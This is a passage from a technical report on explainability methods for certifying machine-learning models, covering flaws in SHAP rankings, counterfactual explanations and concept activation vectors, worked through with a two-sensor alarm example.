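*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) finds fault with both. Günther and colleagues cite its examples of Shapley values that misrepresent what features contribute when they depend on each other in intricate ways. Kumar and colleagues do not think a better average would make the values suitable for everything people want from an explanation.

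Certification mostly concerns the model, so Janzing and colleagues' argument applies well to it. An assessor who wants to know whether the alarm uses both sensors should ask for interventional values, then check how many of the queries used to compute them fall outside the declared operating conditions. The check also matters because, as Popoola and Sheppard report, a dishonest supplier can manipulate the results of SHAP as well as LIME.

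### The argument that SHAP can rank features wrongly

Errors in practice might come from poor sampling or a bad choice of background. But Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that even exact SHAP values, with independent and uniformly distributed features, can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

The definition of relevance here comes from logic. A feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values alone guarantee that output, and irrelevant otherwise.

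Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. As long as x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the coalition payoffs are

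- v(∅) = 0.75, the average of all four outputs
- v({1}) = 1, the average of the two outputs with x₁ = 1
- v({2}) = 1.25, the average of the two outputs with x₂ = 1
- v({1, 2}) = 1.

The Shapley values follow:

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25.

SHAP assigns 0 to the relevant feature, x₁, and the entire attribution to the irrelevant feature, x₂. Learning x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if x₂ is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x₂ is known to be 1, so the two changes average to 0.

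Shapley values can also misrank features when a model's inputs and output are continuous. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, construct such a model, in which the relevant feature again gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings can occur in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

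To find out how common these failures are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables at every input, a total of 1,048,544 cases. The percentages of cases below are calculated from their counts.

| Failure | Functions in which it occurs at least once | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a value other than 0 | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
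| A relevant feature gets 0 | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages for functions overstate how often someone reading a single explanation would encounter the problem. Most Boolean functions are also unlike anything training would produce, so none of these rates can be carried over to a real model. Still, a misranking in one case in ten is too common for an assessor to treat an exact SHAP ranking as proof of which features determined a decision.

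### Replies to the argument

Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend its use because it has proved effective, has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals, and had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. They are right about the citations, but the discoveries are slightly stronger evidence. Even so, a scientist who gets a useful hypothesis from SHAP can test it independently, while an assessor who relies on the ranking itself has no such test.

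Others recommend that domain experts review SHAP's results. Létoffé and colleagues object that expert review is error-prone for complex models. In the two-feature example, an expert would have to notice that x₁ guarantees the output, and an expert who could see that wouldn't need SHAP.

A better defence is that SHAP and the logical test measure different things. SHAP explains the difference between the output and the average output. In the example, the output is 1, the average is 0.75, and learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output. x₂ is not a dummy either, because it changes the output by 2 when x₁ is 0. It is irrelevant only in the sense that this output does not depend on it once x₁ is fixed.

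This defence is consistent with the mathematics but not with much of what people have claimed for the method. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who developed an earlier version of the approach, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the individual prediction being explained, and on that reading the statement is false. An applicant could still use SHAP to describe departures from the average, but would have to say so, and could not present the largest values as the reasons for the decision.

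### Corrected scores

The critics keep Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the characteristic function, and Létoffé and colleagues proposed a new one in 2024. Their v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S at their actual values guarantees the same output, or one close enough to count as the same, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, v({1}) and v({1, 2}) are then 1 and the other two payoffs are 0, so the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In general, a feature gets 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

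The corrected scores need no baseline or averages. An assessor needs to know only the range of each input and which outputs count as the same. For a classifier, outputs count as the same if they lead to the same decision, so the corrected scores depend on the threshold, unlike ordinary attributions of the alarm's score.

The alarm at (1, 1) gets 0.5 for each sensor, since either reading is enough to trigger it. At (0.9, 0.1) the comparison with SHAP is more informative:

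| Alarm at (0.9, 0.1) | SHAP with absence meaning 0 | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 |
| Original, threshold 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Ignores x₂, threshold 0.8 | 0.9 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the first reading is enough to guarantee the alarm, but with 0.95 both readings are necessary. The corrected scores change between these thresholds, while the SHAP scores stay the same. At this input, however, only the SHAP scores differ between the original alarm and the faulty one, because x₂ makes no difference to this decision in either alarm. An assessor who wants to know why the alarm sounded should prefer the corrected scores, while one checking whether the second sensor works at all should prefer SHAP or try another input.

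The corrected scores are also harder to compute, because establishing a guarantee means ruling out every exception. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for some kinds of Boolean circuit whose ordinary SHAP values take only polynomial time to compute. As a less demanding alternative, they ran the SHAP software on a modified target, which is 1 when the output matches the original output and 0 when it doesn't. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. They warn that the modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid such errors, because its target is itself a Boolean classifier and can have the same flaws.

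For larger models, Létoffé and colleagues describe nuSHAP, which samples coalitions. If checking a guarantee against the whole model is too slow, nuSHAP checks it against a finite set of examples and accepts it if it finds no exception. A score of 0 from this mode therefore means only that the feature was irrelevant in those examples, and a rare input outside them could show otherwise.

The paper compares nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples. It measures agreement by rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings match and here puts most of its weight on the top three features. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data to 0.05 on another tabular dataset, and was 0 on MNIST. The paper concludes that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which is too strong for iris but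 fair for most of the larger datasets. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per MNIST image and SHAP took 281, though SHAP was faster on several of the small datasets.

The low overlap does not show which ranking is wrong, because the tools estimate different quantities and both estimates are approximate.

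## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the model decides differently, so unlike gradients and SHAP values, it depends on the alarm's threshold. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted one of £45,000. In their definition, a counterfactual changes some variables, keeps the others constant and produces a different score. Ideally, it changes the values as little as possible.

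To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, they minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model's score, y′ is the score they want and d is a measure of distance. The squared term penalises an x′ whose score is far from y′, and the distance term penalises an x′ that is far from x. They solve for x′, increase λ and solve again, until the score is close enough to y′. Training a network involves a similar calculation, except that training adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes, so the optimiser that trained the network can usually run the search too.

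### The choice of distance

Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − xₖ′| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between its values in the data and their median. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to give counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which people find easier to follow.

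They tried three distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The table shows what two of the students would have needed to get an average prediction.

| Distance | Student with a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39.0 | Student with a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3 |
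|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | 1.5 and 38.4 | 8.4 and 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.0 and 34.0 | 2.9 and 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, divided by the MAD | 3.1 and 34.0 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

Every row uses the same network. Minimising the unscaled distance tends to change the grade average, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, and the resulting counterfactual has an impossible average of 8.4. The other two distances give sensible counterfactuals, but only the last leaves the grade average unchanged.

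Both of these students were white. For the two black students in the same examples, the counterfactuals under all three distances changed the student's race to white. A network that ignored race could not produce this result, because changing race would add distance without changing the score. Counterfactuals are therefore better evidence here than a surrogate, which can rely on race even when the model doesn't. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race, as Wachter and colleagues warn. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the network was using it.

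### Ways of searching

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. In the two-sensor alarm, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, so a search that begins at that input never moves. Half of all random starts lie above the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and a search from any of them returns to (1, 1) because only the distance term has any slope there. A search that begins at (0.1, 0.6) succeeds if λ is large, and with absolute changes it stops near (0.15, 0.65).

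Sampling methods only need to query the model. Growing Spheres, from *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017), generates inputs in all directions around the original input, at increasing distances, until one gets a different decision. It then reduces the number of features that differ from the original. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) describes two other methods. CERTIFAI uses a genetic algorithm, and FACE searches for short paths weighted by the density of the data, so that its counterfactuals are feasible. None of these methods can prove that the counterfactual it finds is the closest one.

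Exact solvers can prove that no input within a given distance is a counterfactual. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi et al., 2019) introduced a method called MACE, which translates the model, the distance and any constraints into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. For the alarm at (1, 1), the solver would find one within a total change of 1.3, such as (0.35, 0.35), and prove that none exists within 1.2. Repeating the check at distances between 1.2 and 1.3 would give a more precise distance to the nearest counterfactual.

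*NICE* (2021), which introduces a rival method, reports that MACE can always find a counterfactual but that its solver makes it slow. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that MACE found closer counterfactuals than earlier optimisation methods did. Although its name includes "model-agnostic", MACE needs the model written out as a formula, so an assessor who can only query the model cannot use it.

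### The two-sensor alarm from (1, 1)

The nearest point on the alarm's decision boundary in straight-line distance is (0.4, 0.4), which is √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85 away. The alarm still sounds there but stops just past it, for example at (0.39, 0.39). If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, every point on the boundary from (0, 0.8) to (0.8, 0) is 1.2 away. Changing one sensor's reading alone cannot stop the alarm, because the other sensor's reading of 1 is enough to trigger it.

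Scaling each change by how much the sensor's readings typically vary breaks the tie. If the second sensor's readings vary twice as much as the first's, a change to x₂ counts half as much toward the distance, and the nearest boundary point becomes (0.8, 0). If the first sensor's readings vary more, it becomes (0, 0.8). The first result would suggest that the alarm depends mainly on the second sensor, and the second result that it depends mainly on the first, although the alarm uses both readings in the same way. An applicant who submits counterfactuals should therefore state the distance measure and the data used to scale it.

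Counterfactuals distinguish the original alarm from the versions that average or multiply the readings, although all three have the same Integrated Gradients and SHAP values at (1, 1) when the baseline is (0, 0).

| Alarm | Nearest boundary point to (1, 1) | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 0.8 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.85 |
| Original, threshold 0.95 | (0.475, 0.475) | 0.74 |
| Averages the readings | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.28 |
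| Multiplies the readings | (0.89, 0.89) | 0.15 |
| Ignores x₂ | (0.8, 1) | 0.20 |

The counterfactual for the faulty alarm in the last row is also a failed test. At (0.79, 1) the readings add up to 1.79, far above the required 0.8, but the alarm is silent. An assessor can act on this failure without a theory of explanation. If the input is (0, 0), however, the faulty alarm's nearest change of decision is at (0.8, 0), where the original alarm also correctly changes its decision. Whether a counterfactual exposes the fault therefore depends on which input the engineer explains.

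The engineer learns the position of one boundary point in one direction from the input, but not the shape of the boundary around it. An alarm that sounds whenever either reading reaches 0.4 has the same nearest point, (0.4, 0.4), but it sounds at (0, 0.5), where the original is silent. The search also reports only the nearest crossing. Suppose a defect silences the original alarm in a tiny patch around (0.05, 0.95). The patch is about 0.95 from (1, 1) in a straight line, farther than (0.4, 0.4), so a search that minimizes straight-line distance misses it. An exact search that minimizes total absolute change would find the patch, because by that measure it is only about 1 away, closer than (0.4, 0.4).

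### Several answers at once

With so many possible counterfactuals, reporting one can mislead. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The loss term pushes each answer towards the desired decision y, and the distance term keeps it near the input. K is a matrix of similarities with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant, det(K), favours answers that differ from each other. For two answers a distance D apart, det(K) is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE optimises this objective by gradient descent, then resets slightly changed features to their original values one at a time for as long as the decision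 stays changed.

On four tabular datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues requested ten at once. Methods without a diversity term returned more duplicates or failures as the number grew. In one example, a network trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data to decide on bail denied it to a woman with ten prior offences. She would have got bail if the charge had been a misdemeanour and she had had nine priors, or if she had been Caucasian and nothing else had changed. Someone who saw only the first counterfactual would not have suspected that the network used race. A supplier could therefore show an assessor the harmless counterfactual and leave out the other.

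Mothilal and colleagues also tested how well a few counterfactuals convey the local decision boundary. To approximate a person's guess, they gave each new input the decision of whichever was nearest, the original input or one of its counterfactuals. On census income data, with four counterfactuals from DiCE, guesses for the new inputs closest to the original scored 0.44 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while LIME scored 0.19. DiCE also did better in most other settings, although LIME used 5,000 samples for each explanation.

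Neither score is high, and the alarm illustrates one possible reason. Guessing by the nearest example puts the boundary halfway between (1, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), along x₁ + x₂ = 1.4, and wrongly predicts silence for half of all inputs. A person who knew that counterfactuals lie right at the boundary would guess better. Mothilal and colleagues consider a study with people the proper test and leave it for later work.

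### Why the nearest image looks like noise

For an image classifier, the nearest input with a different decision usually looks the same as the original to a person. Near a given image, a small change δ alters the score by about w · δ, where w is the gradient. The smallest straight-line change that lowers the score by c is then

δ = −c w / ‖w‖²,

which is a faint negative of the gradient, and raw gradients look speckled. The change can be faint because there are so many pixels. If each of 10,000 pixels has a slope of 0.01 in one direction or the other, adjusting every pixel by 1% of the brightness range in the right direction moves the score by 1.

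Such images are adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues point out that an adversarial example is usually defined as the smallest change that alters the classification, which is also the definition of a counterfactual. They suspect that these images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual must be a possible input as well as a close one. An adversarial example still shows correctly how close the model's decision boundary is to the original image, but it does not help an engineer who wants to know which visible features matter.

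Researchers use a generative model to restrict the search for counterfactuals to realistic images. Many now use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in steps. The search adds noise to the original photograph and removes it again, while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards another class. Removing the noise also tends to erase changes that don't resemble anything in the training images.

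The classifier was trained on clean photographs, however, and halfway through the process the image is still noisy. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier methods either removed all the noise at every step, which is slow, or made a rough one-step estimate of the clean image, which can mislead the classifier. FiRe keeps the noise at one level, uses a network that predicts the clean image directly, and stops once the classifier gives the new class a probability of 85%. It produced 1,000 counterfactual faces in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as the strongest earlier method. On chest X-rays, where the task was to remove the pacemaker the classifier had detected, it changed the classifier's decision every time.

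### The generator or the classifier

A success rate of 100% is weak evidence that the pictures show what the classifier relies on. On the pacemaker task, three of the five methods that Zeng and colleagues compared with FiRe also reached 100%, and the worst reached 97.7%. Most of the other scores in the comparison measure realism or how small the edits are, so a good generator can do well on them whatever the classifier uses.

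Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) designed a harder test in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They added a mark like a copyright tag to the corner of some face photographs, so that the mark correlated with smiling, and trained a network on the photographs. They then generated counterfactuals for this network and checked them on a second network, trained from different starting weights to imitate the first. A counterfactual that changes the first network's decision but not the second's probably exploits a quirk of the first network's weights. Finally, a simulated user who knew the truth used the counterfactuals to correct the data, and the researchers retrained the network and measured how many of its errors this removed.

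| Method | Counterfactuals that changed the decision | Of those, changes that held in the copy | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME, FastDiME and ACE are earlier diffusion-based methods, and SCE is the paper's own. DiME changed the classifier's decision for most of the photographs, but only about one in nine attempts gave a change that also held in the imitation classifier used as a check, and its pictures were almost useless for repairing the original. Using a diffusion model evidently doesn't prevent adversarial examples. SCE first trains a smoother imitation of the classifier and follows the imitation's gradients, which avoids many small irregularities, but it stops only when the original classifier changes its decision. The check may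 favour SCE somewhat, since it also relies on an imitation of the original. SCE also led in the repair results, which are more independent. When the classifier was a vision transformer instead, only 63.9% of SCE's changes held, and retraining removed 30.9% of the errors.

The generator partly determines which features change in a visual counterfactual. Suppose an engineer asks for an older version of a face, and the generated picture adds wrinkles and glasses and changes the classifier's decision. The classifier may rely on both features, or the generator may have added glasses because older people in its training photographs often wore them. The engineer can check by removing the glasses and querying the classifier again. If the decision stays changed, the glasses were not needed to change it. DiCE performs the same check on tabular features, and an assessor could require it for any visual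 counterfactual.

A generator can also hide a fault. If it has never produced anything like a copyright tag, the search can't add one, even if the classifier relies heavily on such tags. FiRe also confines visible edits to the largest connected region highlighted in a SmoothGrad map, so if a classifier relied on two separate parts of the image, FiRe might reveal only one of them. Each dataset needs a new generator, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours to train on four processors, and an applicant would have to show that this extra network was adequate.

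*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model with a built-in classifier instead of a separate one. Users switch human-readable concepts on or off, and the model adjusts the relevant parts of the image. The image and the decision come from the same system, which removes much of the ambiguity. But the counterfactuals explain that new system, so an applicant seeking to certify an existing detector would have to replace it to use this method.

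### Changing the input and changing the world

The counterfactual explanation "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" describes what the model would do if income changed and every other input stayed the same. An applicant who earns more by changing jobs may also have a new address and a shorter time with their employer, which may also affect the model's decision. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods such as DiCE work with the trained model, so their explanations describe the model rather than the process that generates the data.

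Wachter and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain. They also argue that treating variables as independent suits a person checking their file for errors, since a clerk can mistype one entry without affecting the others. The assumption is less suitable for advising someone what to change. When Mothilal and colleagues examined counterfactuals that changed a person's education, more than a third were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age.

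Recourse is what a person can do to get a different decision. Later work on causal recourse by Karimi and colleagues replaced the search for the nearest input with a search for the set of actions that takes the least effort. A causal model predicts how each action affects the other variables, and the decision has to change once all those effects have occurred. Suppose the alarm's sensors measure pressure at two points in a pipe, and any drop upstream at x₁ passes in full to x₂ downstream. Lowering the upstream pressure by just over 0.6 stops the alarm, because both readings fall below 0.4. Measured by the size of the changes made, the effort is half the 1.2 that the input-based calculation gives, because the downstream pressure falls without a separate action. Acting only on the downstream pressure never stops the alarm.

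The causal model also separates points that tied before. Normal operation of this pipe could produce (0.39, 0.39), but (0, 0.79) would need a blockage or a broken sensor. Both inputs are legitimate tests of the program, as with interventional SHAP values. But an engineer assessing hazards needs to know which of them can happen, and must learn that from the plant rather than the model.

### After retraining

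Mothilal and colleagues explicitly assume that the model does not change, but a lender may retrain its model before the applicant has earned the extra income. Retraining most easily invalidates the counterfactuals closest to the boundary. If it moved the alarm's boundary from 0.8 to 0.75, the alarm would sound at (0.39, 0.39), where it used to be silent.

One remedy is to go further past the boundary. The alarm stays silent at (0.35, 0.35) as long as the boundary remains above 0.7, though the total change rises from just over 1.2 to 1.3. Some methods already include a margin. DiCE's loss does not reach zero until the probability of the desired class is about 73%, and FiRe requires 85%. DiCE's later step of restoring small changes can reduce its margin, however. In a diabetes example, Wachter and colleagues aimed for a risk score of 0.5 and reported counterfactuals at 0.51, which leave almost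 no room for the model to change.

Bender and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first, which gives some idea of how well visual counterfactuals would survive retraining. On ordinary face photographs without the planted tag, 98% of ACE's changes also worked on the copy, compared with 91% of DiME's and 78% of FastDiME's. Real retraining is probably a harsher test, because the new model learns from new data and isn't trained to agree with the old one.

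Counterfactuals can be useful in certification even when a later version of the model decides them differently. Engineers can store the approved version's counterfactuals with the decisions the requirements call for, and test every later version on them, including the one converted for the aircraft's hardware. Counterfactuals lie so close to the decision boundary that rounding the weights may be enough to reverse a decision, so these tests are likely to detect small shifts that ordinary test cases miss.

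## Concept activation vectors

The methods so far explain a model through its inputs. An assessor can readily interpret a loan model's inputs, such as income and debt, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels. If an assessor suspects that a cow detector relies on grass, there is no "grass" input to switch off or look up in a list of attributions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to test the influence of such concepts directly. The user supplies example images of a concept, and TCAV measures how a class's score changes when the network's internal activations move towards that concept.

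### How TCAV works

The method has six steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Choose a hidden layer and record the activations a(x) that the network produces there for each image x.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the concept activations from the random ones.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This vector v is the CAV.
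5. For each image of the class under study, such as each zebra photograph, compute how fast the class score rises as the activations move along v.
6. Count the share of those images for which the score rises.

If g is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the class score, step 5 computes the directional derivative

S(x) = lim [g(a(x) + εv) − g(a(x))] / ε, as ε → 0.

This equals ∇g(a(x)) · v, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations multiplied by the CAV. Step 6 then gives

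TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images).

If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, "striped" scores 0.9. Only the sign of S counts, so a strong effect and a barely measurable one contribute equally.

Even a meaningless set of images yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random images each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a direction with no consistent effect. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of random CAVs, which come from classifiers trained to separate one random set of images from another.

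An engineer can also replace the random images with examples of a contrasting concept, such as dotted textures. The result, a relative CAV, measures whether moving from dots towards stripes raises the score.

### Stripes, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. For the class "zebra", they compared striped, dotted and zigzagged textures. "Dotted" scored high in one layer but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important. TCAV also linked red to fire engines, the concept "female" to aprons, and a racial group to ping-pong balls, although neither network had labels for gender or race.

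The zebra result was expected, so it is weak evidence that the method works. For a stronger test, the researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The networks differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption, from never to always. Each network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both, and its accuracy on photographs without captions roughly indicated which it used.

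For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the object had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the object's TCAV score. The TCAV scores thus agreed well with the accuracy results, though the researchers had planted the captions themselves and so knew which two concepts to compare.

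They then showed 50 online workers saliency maps of the same networks, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the object and the caption were to the model. Workers picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right. No workers judged the networks from TCAV scores, so the study is evidence against the maps but doesn't show that people read TCAV well.

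One medical test of concept activation vectors used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (the most severe). At level 4, the concepts doctors use for that diagnosis scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, the network was also sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2, which is consistent with its tendency to grade level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at level 1. An assessor could use such a finding to explain a known pattern of errors and to choose further test cases.

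### The two-sensor alarm seen from its hidden unit

The alarm has one hidden unit, so the layer's activation is the single number h, and the rest of the network computes f = 1 − h. Let "sensor 1 high" mean a first reading of at least 0.8, with the second reading anywhere between 0 and 1. The activation h averages about 0.007 for such inputs and 0.167 for random ones. A CAV of length 1 in one dimension can only be +1 or −1, and it is −1 here because the concept goes with a lower h. The score also falls by 1 for each unit of h, so

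S = (−1) × (−1) = 1

for every input, and the TCAV score is 1.0. "Sensor 2 high" has the same CAV and the same score.

Both scores are right in that a high reading on either sensor tends to raise the alarm's score. But the hidden unit responds only to the sum of the readings, so no measurement there can distinguish the two sensors. A relative CAV shows this, because a classifier trained to distinguish "sensor 1 high" from "sensor 2 high" using h alone does no better than guessing. Concepts that share a direction like this are entangled. Any other concept that goes with a low h would also score 1.0. For example, if both readings tended to be high in the afternoon, "afternoon" would score 1.0 even though the time of day is not an input to the alarm.

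At (1, 1), the gradient with respect to the readings is zero, but S is 1 because TCAV starts after the ReLU and measures the effect of changing h directly. Since h is already 0 there, moving along the CAV would make it negative, so the sensitivity of 1 refers to a state that no pair of readings can produce.

An engineer could also treat the two readings as the layer. The CAV for "sensor 1 high" is then (1, 0). S is 1 where the alarm is on and the score is still rising, and 0 where the score is flat. If the inputs that trigger the alarm are spread evenly, the TCAV score is 0.18/0.68, or 0.26. Compared with 0.5, this looks like a negative influence, even though raising x₁ never lowers the score, because step 6 counts a sensitivity of zero as if it were negative. Random CAVs average 0.13 on these inputs, so comparing with them, as Nicolson and colleagues do, gives the right answer.

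For the faulty alarm that ignores x₂, the result at the hidden unit depends on the example readings:

| Alarm | Example readings | "Sensor 1 high" | "Sensor 2 high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vary independently | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ignores x₂ | Vary independently | 1.0 | 0 or 1 in each run, averaging 0.5 |
| Ignores x₂ | Always agree | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the example readings vary independently, a high x₂ has no effect on the faulty alarm's h, and chance determines the sign of the CAV. The significance test would then reject "sensor 2 high" and expose the fault. If the examples come from flights where the sensors always agreed, a high x₂ always comes with a high x₁, and the faulty alarm gets the same scores as the original. Conditional Shapley values hid the fault for the same reason.

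### Layers, related concepts and position

The engineer has to choose which layer of a deep network to compute a CAV in. Kim and colleagues found that a linear classifier can recognise simple concepts such as colours from the activations in any layer, but recognises objects better from later layers. Even a concept that is easy to recognise in every layer can score differently in each. Nicolson and colleagues tested "striped" on a ResNet-50 image classifier, and the linear classifiers behind the CAVs were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. In the last of these layers, stripes seemed to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while in earlier layers these classes seemed insensitive to stripes.

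They also explain why CAVs from two layers rarely match. Two CAVs match only if adding the first to the earlier activations has exactly the same effect as adding the second to the later ones. They prove that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats periodically along the CAV. They think a trained network is unlikely to have that form.

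Each pair of concept and class received a score for agreement between layers, from 0, when half the layers lie on each side of the random baseline, to 1, when all lie on the same side. Across 16 concepts and 6 classes in the ResNet-50, the average was 0.87. But 14% of the pairs scored 0.5 or less, so for those pairs at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. An assessor should therefore ask for results from several layers.

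Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for experiments on entanglement. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape were independent, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. Both had to detect striped triangles of any colour. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in several layers, but in the second network, "red" also scored high.

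They consider the score for "red" misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among its 5,000 test images, and so probably did not use colour. That result isn't conclusive, because a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still make no mistakes if red appeared only on triangles. Testing the network on red striped squares would settle the question, and the TCAV score at least gives an engineer a reason to do so.

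A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. If every concept example has stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". An engineer can check for this in a convolutional network by arranging the CAV's values in the layer's grid of positions and computing the length of the vector at each position. If the CAV does not depend on position, these lengths are about equal. Nicolson and colleagues also create position-dependent CAVs deliberately. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while those for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ from random. A similar pair of CAVs could help show whether a pedestrian detector treats the two sides of the road alike.

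### The choice of examples

The choice of examples that lack the concept also affects the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it on medical concepts such as irregular streaks. When random skin images served as the examples without the concept, the concept classifiers were 50% to 65% accurate, in many cases little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with images in which experts had marked the concept as absent.

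The better accuracy was misleading. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their CAVs should point in different directions, but with the "absent" images they were more similar to each other than to any other concept's CAV. The researchers suspect this was because both CAVs were trained with the same contrast images. A classifier trained this way may learn to detect vascular structures of any kind, and its CAV would then be mislabeled.

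Nicolson and colleagues concluded that nobody should interpret the resulting TCAV scores, even though they looked sensible. Irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. An assessor who saw only the scores would have had no warning of a problem, so an applicant should also submit the accuracy of each concept classifier and the similarities between the CAVs.

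Possible cheating cues were easier to define. CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders came from classifiers that were 80% to 90% accurate. The effect of rulers was still unclear, because a ruler appeared to raise the malignancy score in one layer and lower it in another, and the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than 1%.

Sorting other images by their similarity to a CAV can show what the CAV represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

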